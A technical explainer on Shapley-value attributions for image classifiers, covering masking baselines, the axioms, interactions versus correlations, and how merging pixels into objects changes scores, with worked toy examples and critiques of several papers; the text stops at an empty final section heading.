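# How Shapley-style attributions of image classifiers change when pixels are grouped into objects

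## How Shapley values are applied to an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a number for each class on its list, such as cat, stove or flagpole. A higher number means stronger support for that class. These numbers don't show which parts of the image produced them. Attribution methods try to identify those parts by giving each part of the image a score for its share in one class's number.

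One family of these methods takes its rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition and applied it to landlords, peasants and glove traders. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought it into mainstream machine learning in 2017 with the SHAP framework.

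### One image and one class as a game

Shapley values are calculated for one image and one class at a time. The players are the parts of the image, and N is the set of all players. A coalition S is any subset of N left visible. Masking replaces everything outside S with a baseline, such as plain grey. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output for the chosen class on the masked image.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) defines v(S) as the class's logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, so it can be negative. The class stays the same even if the classifier would give a heavily masked picture of a cat another label. The value v(N) is the logit for the original image, and v(∅) is the logit for an image made entirely of baseline values. The latter need not be zero, because the classifier produces a logit even for a plain grey image.

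A baseline is needed because a classifier cannot accept an image with missing pixels. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses a constant mid-grey. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices: all zeros (black, in an image), the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred copy of the input. The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, for example, masking a pure black pixel in a picture of a black cat changes nothing, so that pixel scores zero however much the classifier depends on the cat being black.

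### The Shapley value

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in output when i becomes visible:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A player has one marginal contribution for every coalition it could join, and these can differ a great deal. The Shapley value of player i, written φᵢ, averages them over all possible orders of revealing the players one at a time, starting from the baseline image. Each order contributes the change in the output when player i is revealed, and all orders count equally.

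Many orders place the same players ahead of i, so it saves work to group them. If n is the number of players, the members of S can come first in |S|! different arrangements, and the players left over after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements, out of n! orders in all. That gives the usual formula, with the sum running over every coalition S that does not contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

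Suppose an image of a bird has three players, the head, the wing and the tail, and a toy classifier outputs 1 for "bird" when all three are visible and 0 otherwise. The players can be added in six orders, and the table lists each player's marginal contribution in each order.

| Order of appearance | Head | Wing | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, wing, tail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| head, tail, wing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
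| wing, head, tail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| wing, tail, head | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tail, head, wing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tail, wing, head | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The part added last gets the full credit of 1, and each part comes last in two of the six orders, so each part's Shapley value is 1/3. The formula gives the same value for the head, which changes the output only when added to the coalition {wing, tail}, whose weight is 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3.

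The averaging is needed because the drops recorded when each part is removed from the complete image may not add up to the classifier's output. In this game, each removal lowers the output by 1, so the three drops total 3 for an output of 1. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same kind of game to show why players cannot simply receive their marginal contributions.

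Removal can also understate a part's contribution. If the toy classifier instead outputs 1 when the head and at least one of two wings are visible, removing a single wing from the complete image does not change the output. Yet each wing has a Shapley value of 1/6, because in one order out of six it appears after the head and before the other wing. The head gets the remaining 2/3. This is the glove market that Shapley analysed, with one left glove (the head) and two right ones (the wings).

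### What the axioms fix and what they leave open

Four properties single out the Shapley value from every other way of dividing the output:

- Efficiency: the scores of all players add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the output for the full image and the output for the baseline.
- Symmetry: two players get equal scores if swapping one for the other never changes the value of a coalition.
- Null player: a player that never changes the output, whatever else is visible, scores zero.
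- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

This sketch of the proof that only one rule satisfies all four properties follows Sarpong and Commey. We first shift v so that v(∅) = 0. The shifted v is then a weighted sum of "all-needed" games like the first bird example, in which the output is 1 if every member of some set T is visible and 0 otherwise. In each of these games, the null player property gives zero to every player outside T, while symmetry and efficiency give each member 1/|T|. By linearity, each player's value for v is the weighted sum of its values in these games, so the four properties allow only one rule.

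The axioms determine the scores uniquely only once the list of players has been chosen. They apply equally well to pixels, square patches and whole objects, and give no reason to prefer one list over another, but the choice affects the scores. If the bird's head is split into an eye and a beak, both of them needed, there are four players instead of three, and each gets 1/4. The head's total share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the image and the classifier haven't changed.

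Prabhakaran and colleagues keep the Shapley rule and change only the players, from pixels or patches to nested shapes extracted from the image. In their view, a pixel means little in isolation, the edges of a patch follow a grid rather than the picture, and a superpixel (a small segment of similar colour) may split one structure or merge several. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) adds object proposals and semantic masks to the possible players. These are regions that a separate program has marked as likely objects or as belonging to a nameable category.

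### Why practical tools already group pixels

A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, and an exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every one of them. Twenty players make about a million coalitions, which Sarpong and Commey give as roughly the limit of exact calculation. If each pixel is a player, a standard 224 × 224 input has 50,176 players, and the number of coalitions has more than 15,000 digits. Better programming is unlikely to make exact calculation practical in general, because the problem is at least #P-hard, as Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) note in *ShapBPT*, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for counting problems that hard.

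Averaging over randomly drawn pixel orders gives an estimate of the Shapley values that is right on average, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of orders. But a single pass through all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image takes that many runs of the classifier, and a hundred passes take about five million. Nagarajan and colleagues instead divide each 224 × 224 image into an 8 × 8 grid, so that each player is a patch of 784 pixels. They draw 100 random orders of the 64 patches, which comes to 6,400 output changes per image.

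Most tools make some compromise of this kind. LIME, a popular method that does not use Shapley values, divides the image into segments and tests the classifier with different segments hidden. A common way to make segments is the SLIC algorithm, which clusters pixels by colour and position into superpixels. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), superpixels reduce thousands of pixels to a few hundred units.

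According to Rashid and colleagues, SHAP's own tool for images, the Partition Explainer, halves the image along its longer side, then keeps halving the pieces until it reaches single pixels or a fixed limit on classifier runs. In their tests the limit was between 100 and 1,000 runs, far too few to reach most pixels. The tool splits each remaining rectangle's contribution equally among its pixels, so the heatmap largely shows scores for rectangles rather than individual pixels.

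Arranging features in a hierarchy can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives the example of 50 features, which have about 10¹⁵ coalitions but need only 4,096 evaluations when arranged in three levels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) rates SHAP as tractable for regions but too computationally demanding for pixels, and warns that scores for raw pixels can look noisy or biologically implausible.

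Grouping pixels is already normal practice, mostly because it reduces computation, so its popularity isn't evidence that a group's score describes the classifier's behavior better than individual pixel scores do. The usual argument for that claim is that an object's pixels belong together.

### Correlation and interaction

Pixels can belong together in two quite different senses. Take a photograph of a gas stove with a lit burner.

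Correlation between pixels is a property of the data and doesn't depend on the classifier. In photographs of flames, for example, a bright orange pixel tends to have bright orange neighbours, so you can usually guess a pixel's colour from the one next to it.

Parts of an image interact in a classifier when the effect of one part on the output depends on which other parts are visible. Nagarajan and colleagues found an example in a picture of a stove. When little else of the stove was visible, revealing the fire tended to raise the logit for "stove". In one coalition that already showed strong evidence, revealing the fire lowered the logit from 9.00 to 7.80.

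For two players the interaction has a simple formula:

I({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

The interaction of a pair is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members. For a larger set T, the interaction I(T) is v(T) minus v(∅) and minus the interactions of all smaller sets inside T, where a single player's interaction is its effect on its own. These interactions are the weights on the all-needed games in the uniqueness proof, so the Shapley value splits each I(T) equally among the members of T. In the first bird example, the three parts together have an interaction of 1 and every smaller set has an interaction of 0.

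Neither property implies the other. Let a classifier output the sum of two pixel values, x₁ + x₂, and suppose the two pixels are identical in every image ever taken. The correlation is perfect and the interaction is zero. Now let the output be the product x₁x₂, a running example in Sarpong and Commey, and let the two pixels vary independently across images. For an image with both pixels at 1 and a baseline of zero, the interaction is 1 and each pixel scores 1/2, with no correlation anywhere. (The baseline matters even here. If it leaves the first pixel at 1 and sets only the second to 0, the interaction vanishes and the second pixel gets all the credit.)

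In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) show how easily interactions between features can be confused with dependencies between them. They study how well features predict an outcome, such as house prices, across a whole dataset, not a classifier's output for one image. They construct two datasets, one in which two features neither interact nor correlate and another in which they do both. In both datasets, each feature alone explains half of the variation in the outcome and the pair explains all of it, so these figures can't distinguish the datasets. They match because, in the second dataset, the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the loss from the overlap.

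In the image game as defined here, with a fixed baseline, the value function v depends on the classifier, the image and the baseline, but not directly on the distribution of the data. Correlations in the data can still affect v through the classifier's training. Nagarajan and colleagues put a red marker on every dog picture in a training set, on 30% of the cat pictures and on none of the bird pictures. In the trained network, the marker raised the "cat" logit when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when much of it was. Correlations can also enter v directly if the masking rule fills in hidden pixels based on the visible ones, but not if it uses a plain grey or black baseline.

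In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) claim that Shapley values for pixels fail to account for correlations between pixels. Ideally, they say, one would identify correlated pixels, such as those belonging to the same object, and compute a single Shapley value for the whole group. In a footnote, they distinguish correlation from interaction, which they think the Shapley value already handles by averaging over coalitions. Their main support is a thought experiment about a perfect classifier that is never affected by the loss of one pixel.

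They score neurons inside the network rather than objects, because the number of possible pixel groups grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They argue that a neuron responds to a group of correlated pixels. Neuron scores did better than pixel scores in their tests, which they suggest may be because pixel scores neglect correlations between pixels.

The claim has two parts, and the second does not necessarily follow from the first. Pixels in a clear sky are strongly correlated without forming an object, and the parts of one object can differ widely in colour. More importantly, with a fixed baseline, giving an object a single value changes the list of players but does not change the correlations in the data. If the object's score then differs from the sum of its pixels' scores, the difference must come from the value function v.

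## Why scores for single pixels can miss an object's effect

Khakzar and colleagues base their case for scoring whole objects on a thought experiment in an appendix. They imagine an oracle, a classifier that always gives the right answer. Blanking out one pixel of a dog in a photograph still leaves a dog, so the oracle's output doesn't change. They claim that this holds "in any coalition".

The argument is convincing for the complete photograph. But the coalitions in a Shapley calculation also include images in which most of the dog is already grey, where removing one more pixel can't always be harmless.

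### Adding an object one pixel at a time

Let G be the set of the object's m pixels, g₁ to gₘ, and let S be any coalition that contains none of them. Starting from S, add the object's pixels one by one. Each step changes the output by one pixel's marginal contribution, and the steps add up to the effect of the whole object:

v(S ∪ G) − v(S) = Σₖ [ v(S ∪ {g₁, …, gₖ}) − v(S ∪ {g₁, …, gₖ₋₁}) ]

Every intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last outputs remain. The equation holds for any classifier, any S and any order of the pixels.

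Suppose that no single pixel changes the output in any coalition. Every term on the right is then zero, so the left side is zero for every S. An oracle that met this condition literally would give the same output with the dog as without it. Merging the dog's pixels into one player wouldn't help, because the merged player would also score zero.

An object can change a classifier's output substantially even when each of its pixels contributes very little. If adding an object's m pixels one at a time changes the output by D in total, their marginal contributions average D/m, whatever the order. For example, when an object of 5,000 pixels raises a logit by 10, the average contribution is 0.002 per pixel. A contribution that small is easy to mistake for zero, but treating all 5,000 as zero would miss the object's entire effect.

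A more charitable reading is that "any coalition" means any selection of background pixels, with the rest of the dog always visible. The claim is then consistent, and plausible for a robust classifier, but it implies much less about Shapley values. In a random order, a given pixel in an object of m pixels comes after all the object's other pixels with probability 1/m. For an object of 100 pixels, the thought experiment therefore determines the pixel's marginal contribution in only 1% of the orders.

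The experimental support that Khakzar and colleagues cite has the same limit. In earlier work, Marco Ancona and colleagues removed either single pixels or patches from an otherwise complete image and got different maps, with the patches giving the more meaningful ones. The thought experiment is right about such removals. But neither kind of map averages over coalitions, as Shapley values do, so the comparison is evidence only about removal.

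The earlier example of a bird with two interchangeable wings showed that removal can miss a part that matters. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives a similar example, a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one does not change the output, and the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change, is also zero.

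### An object that needs 60 of its 100 pixels

Suppose an object has 100 pixels, and a larger version of that toy network outputs 1 when at least 60 of them are visible and 0 otherwise. The background has no effect on the output.

Removing one pixel from the full image leaves at least 99 of the object's 100 pixels, so the output stays at 1. Single-pixel removal therefore gives every pixel a score of 0, and the resulting map doesn't distinguish the object from the background. Removing 40 of the object's pixels still doesn't change the output, but removing a 41st leaves 59, and the output drops to 0.

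A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel is added, taken over all orders of adding the pixels. In every order, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the 60th object pixel is added. Each of the object's 100 pixels is equally likely to be the 60th, so each has a Shapley value of 1/100. If the whole object is treated as a single player, its Shapley value is 1.

Removing single pixels therefore misses the object's effect entirely, while Shapley values capture all of it but divide it among many pixels, so each pixel's score is small. In this example, the pixel scores add up to the score the object gets when it is treated as one player. The two can differ when the object interacts with its surroundings.

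The threshold of 60 isn't special, as the table shows.

| Object pixels needed | Effect of removing one | Fewest removals that change the output | Shapley value of each pixel | Object as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1/100 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 41 | 1/100 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 2 | 1/100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1/100 | 1 |

Removing one pixel at a time gives each pixel a score of 0 for every threshold up to 99. At a threshold of 100, each pixel scores 1, so the scores total 100 even though the output is only 1. The Shapley values are the same at every threshold. This makes them more stable, but they don't show whether the classifier needs one visible pixel or all 100 to recognise the object. The object's single score of 1 doesn't show this either. To find out how much of the object the classifier needs, one has to remove different amounts of it and observe the output.

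When credit is spread over many pixels, each pixel's score is also hard to estimate. In a sample of 100 random orders for the 60-of-100 classifier, each order gives all its credit to one pixel. On average, about 37 of the 100 pixels get no credit, so their estimated score is zero, while a few get 3/100 or more. The resulting map is speckled, even though the classifier treats all 100 pixels alike. Reducing a pixel's standard error to a tenth of its score takes about 10,000 orders, but one order is enough to measure the object's total, which is exactly 1 in every order. The problem is usually worse in a real image with thousands of object pixels, and some of the noise in pixel maps may come from sampling rather than from the Shapley values themselves.

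A feature can also be redundant because of the data. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, describe a chain of three measurements in which the second is the first plus noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. They value a set of measurements by how well it predicts the outcome. The first two add nothing to the prediction once the third is known, so removing either from the full set does not lower the set's value. They still have Shapley values of 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for the third, because each can improve the prediction when it is added before the third.

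In that chain, the redundancy comes from correlation, which matters because the value function measures prediction across a whole dataset. In the 60-of-100 game, it comes from the classifier's own rule, so every number in the table would stay the same even if the object's pixels varied independently across images.

Zheng and Raskutti want to find features that a user can drop, so they replace the Shapley average of a feature's marginal contributions with the minimum. This can be sensible for selecting features one at a time, but it would be a poor way to find an object. In the 60-of-100 game, the minimum is zero for every pixel, so dropping all the pixels with a minimum of zero would remove the whole object.

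### When the null player axiom applies

Zhou, Xiao and Weng make a similar mistake in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, where they argue from the axioms. They discuss convolutional networks, whose filters each respond to a small neighbourhood of pixels. A filter's response may barely change when one pixel of a region is removed, as long as the region's other pixels are present. They conclude from this that the null player axiom, which they call the dummy axiom, wrongly gives every pixel in the region a score of about zero.

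The axiom applies only to a player that makes no difference to any coalition. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) gives the same condition, and so do Zhou and colleagues, a page before they apply the axiom to convolutional networks. A pixel that makes no difference while its neighbours are visible may still make a difference when many of them are hidden. In the 60-of-100 game, removing any one pixel from the full object changes nothing, but adding that pixel when exactly 59 others are visible changes the output by 1, so the axiom does not restrict its score. The axiom also cannot show that a score is "about" zero, because it only implies a score of exactly zero when its condition holds.

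Zhou and colleagues' formula doesn't match their description. It requires a pixel to have no effect on any coalition within its own region G, even one with few or no neighbours. If every pixel in the region met this requirement, adding them one at a time would never change v, so v(G) would equal v(∅) and the region would have no effect on its own. This is hard to reconcile with their premise that the pixels together activate the filter.

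Even satisfying the formula as written doesn't make a pixel a null player, because the formula leaves out coalitions that include pixels outside the object. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a certain bird pixel and a certain sky pixel are both visible, and 0 otherwise. When only bird pixels are visible, the bird pixel never changes the output. Its Shapley value is still 1/2, because it comes after the sky pixel in half of the orders in which pixels can be added.

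Zhou and colleagues also describe the contributions of two pixels on the same phone as partly cancelling each other. Redundancy alone can't reduce the total credit, because efficiency fixes the sum of the Shapley values. In the 60-of-100 game, a pixel that gets no credit in one order gets none because another pixel receives it. Cancellation requires marginal contributions of opposite signs. A pixel that raises the output by 1 in half of the orders and lowers it by 1 in the other half has a Shapley value of zero, but it is not a null player.

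A weaker version of their complaint still holds. When many pixels share one effect, each pixel's score is small, and a viewer may overlook it or mistake it for noise. This problem comes from how the map divides and displays the credit, not from the axiom.

### How well separate scores predict masked images

Dividing an object's effect among its pixels preserves the total but leaves out how the pixels work together. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) give a formal measure of that loss for self-attributing networks, which compute their output as a sum of contributions from parts of the input. Each contribution belongs to a single feature in a per-feature network and to a set of features in a group-based one.

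Their measure compares the contributions with what happens when features are added or removed. Write αᵢ for the contribution of group Gᵢ, where a group may have just one member, and let the baseline set missing features to zero. For a set S of features, the two errors are:

Insertion error = | v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of αᵢ over the groups that lie entirely inside S) |

Deletion error = | v(N) − v(N∖S) − (sum of αᵢ over the groups that have any member in S) |

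The total error of each kind is the sum over every possible S. With d features there are 2ᵈ such sets.

For the product x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1, the table compares the true output with the output predicted by adding up the contributions.

| Visible features | True output | Separate scores 0 and 0 | Separate scores 1/2 and 1/2 | One group with score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
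| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total insertion error | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No pair of separate scores has a total error below 1. The total error is |α₁| + |α₂| + |1 − α₁ − α₂|, and the three quantities inside the bars sum to 1, so their absolute values can't sum to less than 1. The Shapley values, 1/2 and 1/2, reach this minimum. A single group containing both features has no error, because it contributes only when both are visible. For deletion, the minimum total error is also 1 for separate scores and 0 for the group.

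You et al. prove a version of this for larger products. Their Theorem 2.3 divides the features into three equal blocks. The output is the product of all features in blocks 1 and 2, plus the product of all features in blocks 2 and 3. Finding the best separate scores is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which a standard technique gives guaranteed lower bounds. The theorem uses this technique to give a lower bound on the total insertion error. A companion theorem gives a lower bound on deletion error in the same way, for a single product of d features.

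Theorem 2.4 shows that if the output is a polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of features, then m groups are enough to bring both errors to zero for every S.

This works because the difference v(S) − v(∅) equals the sum of the interactions I(T) over all nonempty sets T inside S. Giving each set T the contribution I(T) therefore predicts every masked output exactly. No other contributions do so, because the interactions are the only numbers that satisfy this equation for every S.

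You et al. call the features in these polynomials correlated, but neither the error definitions nor the theorems involve a data distribution. The features interact because they are multiplied together, and the bounds would be the same if the features were independent across the dataset. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds two identical pixels, separate scores would have zero error. These results therefore support grouping features that interact, but give no reason to group features only because they are correlated.

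#### What the growing error means

The theorems don't establish how fast the error grows with the number of features. You et al. solved the linear programs for 2 to 20 features, fitted exponential curves to the results and conjectured that the exponential growth continues beyond 20. They take this as a sign that per-feature networks can't model high-dimensional data.

The total errors become large, but so does the number of sets they cover. For a product of 20 features, the least total deletion error is 184,755. Averaged over the roughly one million possible sets, the error is about 0.18 on an output of 1. For the two overlapping products with 18 features, giving every feature a score of zero leaves a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 sets. The average error is only 0.0005 because nearly every masked input gives an output of zero.

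A low error doesn't always mean the scores are useful, either. You et al. prove that for a single product of any size, separate scores can keep the total insertion error at or below 1, by setting every score to zero. Such scores give no credit to features that jointly determine the whole output. Deletion error instead favours giving too much credit. With 20 features, scores of 1/10 each minimise it, although they add up to 2 when the output is 1. The Shapley values, 1/20 each, add up correctly but predict masked inputs poorly, with a total error of 524,287 for both insertion and deletion, or about 1/2 per set on average.

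The bounds also don't limit a per-feature network's accuracy on complete inputs. Its contributions can depend on the whole input, so the scores of 1/2 and 1/2 for x₁x₂ add up to the right answer when nothing is missing. The errors arise when someone uses those contributions to predict the model's output for part of the input.

One group per object is not always enough either. In the 60-of-100 game, a single group of all 100 pixels with a score of 1 predicts an output of 0 when 99 pixels are visible, because the group isn't complete, but the true output is 1. Removing the insertion error entirely requires a group for every set with a nonzero interaction, which here means every set of 60 or more object pixels, or about 3.6 × 10²⁸ groups. A single group exactly describes an object that the classifier recognises only when all its pixels are visible. If the classifier can recognise the object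 from many different parts, the merged score gives the effect of the whole but little information about the parts.

### What scores don't reveal about small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit, which applies to any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency property. Linear means that if a model adds up functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

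The theorems concern using a feature's score to learn how the output responds to a small change in that feature. Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a black baseline of 0, and two classifiers that depend only on this pixel. Both output 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when its brightness is 0.8, but around 0.8 the first classifier's output rises with brightness and the second's falls. The pixel's score is 1 in both cases, so you can't tell from the score whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output.

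The general proof uses the same freedom. It takes any behaviour near the actual input and any desired score, then adjusts the model farther away, where the baseline lies, to produce that score. So a test based only on the scores can't reliably distinguish two kinds of local behaviour. Across all the models the test has to handle, its guaranteed rate of correct detections can't exceed its worst rate of false alarms, which is no better than guessing. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to allow these adjustments, as ordinary neural networks are.

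Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to changes in several features at once, so considering changes to all of an object's pixels together doesn't avoid the problem. A merged score wouldn't avoid it either, because it compares outputs with the object visible and with it masked, and those outputs don't determine how the output changes if the object becomes slightly brighter.

The paper also reports experiments on three image datasets, of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, with ten trained networks for each. The experiments varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. So did LIME and methods based on local gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the poor results are not specific to Shapley values. However, the SHAP scores came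 from a tool that masks groups of pixels, so the experiments don't directly test exact Shapley values for single pixels.

The Shapley value is still correct as an average. In the 60-of-100 game, a pixel's marginal contributions average 1/100, even though removing that pixel from the full image does nothing. But the theorems show that this average doesn't determine the effect of a small change near the actual image. People do infer one from the other; for example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that treated entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the outcome. The theorems give no reason to prefer objects to pixels, and they would still hold if the features in the data were independent.

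For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly. In their example, a watermark covers 10 pixels and the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

Correlation in the data does create a limit when someone trains the model more than once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance across a dataset. If two features are correlated and interchangeable, one training run may rely mostly on the first and the next run mostly on the second. No fixed ranking of the two can then be right for both models, and retraining can reverse their order up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found instability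 of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets. (They also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since Shapley values have both properties.)

Their result is about which of several equally good models training happens to produce, not about the scores for one image and one trained classifier.

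## What happens to the scores when pixels are merged into one object

In the 60-of-100 game, the object's pixel scores add up to its score as a single player, because the background has no effect on the output. Most classifiers also use an object's surroundings, so merging the object's pixels can give it a score higher than, lower than or equal to the sum of its pixel scores. Merging doesn't change the total of all the scores (the efficiency property), so the scores of everything else must together change by the opposite amount.

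### The merged player's Shapley value

As before, let G be the set of the object's m pixels, in a game with n players. Merging replaces these pixels with a single player that is either wholly visible or wholly masked. The other n − m players stay as they were, and so do the classifier, the image and the baseline. The merged player's score is its ordinary Shapley value in the new game, which has n − m + 1 players:

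φ(merged G) = Σ [ |S|! (n − m − |S|)! / (n − m + 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ G) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that contains no pixel of G. With m = 1, this is the usual formula for a single player.

Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto studied this score as a measure of a group's overall influence in a game and called it the generalized Shapley value (*Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, 2007). Kępczyński and Skibski call it the Merge Shapley value and note that several other papers have proposed it under other names (*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, 2026). They list the neuron scores of Khakzar and colleagues as an application.

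*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) starts from Faruk Gul's 1989 version of the Shapley value, which sorts all the players into groups and scores each group. Once the groups are fixed, only one scoring rule satisfies linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the dummy axiom. This is the earlier uniqueness result applied to groups instead of single players, so it doesn't show which grouping to use.

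Nagarajan and colleagues describe scores of this type as a sampling procedure. For the Shapley value, each repetition draws a number from 0 to n − m, all equally likely, and makes a random set of that many other players visible. It then reveals the whole object and records the change in the output. The merged player's score is the average change over many repetitions.

The merged object's score is still an average over very different images. Suppose revealing the object adds 3 to the logit when everything else is masked and subtracts 1 when everything else is visible, with the effect falling steadily as more of the image is revealed. The object then scores +1, although it lowers the logit in the actual photograph. Nagarajan and colleagues call such a part a contextual distractor, and the average can hide its negative effect even after its pixels are merged.

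An object's merged score can differ from the sum of its pixels' scores because the two are averaged over different orders. When pixels arrive in random order, background pixels usually appear between the object's pixels. Merging keeps only the orders in which the object's pixels arrive in one unbroken run. Within such a run, their marginal contributions add up to v(S ∪ G) − v(S), where G is the object and S is the set of pixels that arrived before it. The merged score is the average of this sum over those orders, so it doesn't depend on how the classifier responds to part of the object, such as half a dog. The Owen value uses a similar restriction to score single pixels.

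### Which interactions change the object's score

The Shapley value splits each interaction I(T) equally among the members of T, so we can compare the two scores one interaction at a time. Let T contain t ≥ 1 of the object's pixels and r players from outside the object.

While the pixels are separate, t + r players share I(T) equally, and t of them belong to the object. The sum of the object's pixel scores therefore includes t/(t + r) of the interaction.

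After merging, the t pixels act as one player. The interaction now depends on the merged player and the r outside players all being present. They share it equally, so the object receives 1/(r + 1) of it. Kępczyński and Skibski derive the same weight directly from the formula for the merged player's value.

Subtracting the old share from the new one gives the change in the object's score:

1/(r + 1) − t/(t + r) = − r(t − 1) / [ (r + 1)(r + t) ], multiplied by I(T)

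This is zero when r = 0, because an interaction that lies wholly inside the object is credited to the object whether or not its pixels are merged. It is also zero when t = 1, because merging doesn't reduce the number of players that share the interaction. Merging therefore changes the object's score only through interactions with at least two pixels inside the object and at least one player outside it.

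For those interactions, the factor in front of I(T) is negative, so merging lowers the object's score if the interaction is positive and raises it if negative. Each of the r outside players gains (t − 1)/[(r + 1)(r + t)] of I(T), and their gains together equal the object's loss.

Merging an object's pixels can greatly change its score. If 1,000 object pixels and 99 background pixels share a positive interaction, the object's share of it falls from 91% to 1% when its pixels are merged into a single player.

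When a classifier's output is a sum of effects of single players and pairs, a merged player's score always equals the sum of the separate scores. Kępczyński and Skibski give the example of games on graphs, where a coalition's value is the total weight of the edges between its members. Each edge is an interaction between two players.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern for a different value function, a model's predictive performance over a dataset. In the difference between a group's Shapley importance and the sum of its features' Shapley importances, two-way interactions between groups cancel out, but higher-order ones remain.

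*groupShapley* (2021) gives conditions under which scoring groups directly yields the same result as adding up single-feature scores. The conditions are that the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and that the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because the paper's method averages over the missing features. With a fixed baseline, the condition on the model is enough, and even that is stricter than necessary, since the two results stay equal when there are pairwise interactions between groups.

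The formula for the change contains no correlations, so merging perfectly correlated pixels leaves their total unchanged if the classifier simply adds them up.

### Three classifiers with identical pixel scores

An example image has three parts: a dog's head (part 1), its body (part 2) and its lead (part 3). Three toy classifiers output 1 for "dog" under different conditions and 0 otherwise. Each treats the parts alike, so every part has a Shapley value of 1/3. The table shows the Shapley values after the head and body become one player.

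| Condition for an output of 1 | Interaction of each single part | Interaction of each pair | Interaction of all three | Head + body, separate | Head and body, merged | Lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts visible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 |
| At least one part visible | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 |
| At least two parts visible | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 → 0 |

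Only the interaction of all three parts has two members inside the merged group and one outside, so t = 2, r = 1 and the factor is −1/6. In the first two classifiers this interaction is 1, so merging lowers the combined score of head and body by 1/6, from 2/3 to 1/2. In the "any two" classifier it is −2, so merging raises the score by 1/3, from 2/3 to 1.

Considering the orders in which the parts appear gives the same results. The last part to appear gets the credit when the classifier needs all three, and the first gets it when any one is enough. Merging leaves two players, and each comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so each scores 1/2 under both classifiers. In the "any two" game, the second part to appear gets the credit while the parts are separate. After merging, the dog supplies two parts at once, so it gets all the credit whether it appears first or last.

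Merging has the same effect on the scores in both classifiers, even though the parts depend completely on one another in the first and are complete substitutes in the second. A drop in an object's score after merging therefore isn't evidence that its pixels depend on one another.

The lead's score of zero in the "any two" game is also easy to misread. It correctly measures what the lead adds to a whole dog or to no dog, but the lead changes the output when exactly one of the head and the body is visible, for example when a fence hides the body. The lead therefore isn't a null player in the original game. Its score becomes zero because merging the head and the body removes every coalition that contains only one of them.

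### How area and segmentation affect the score

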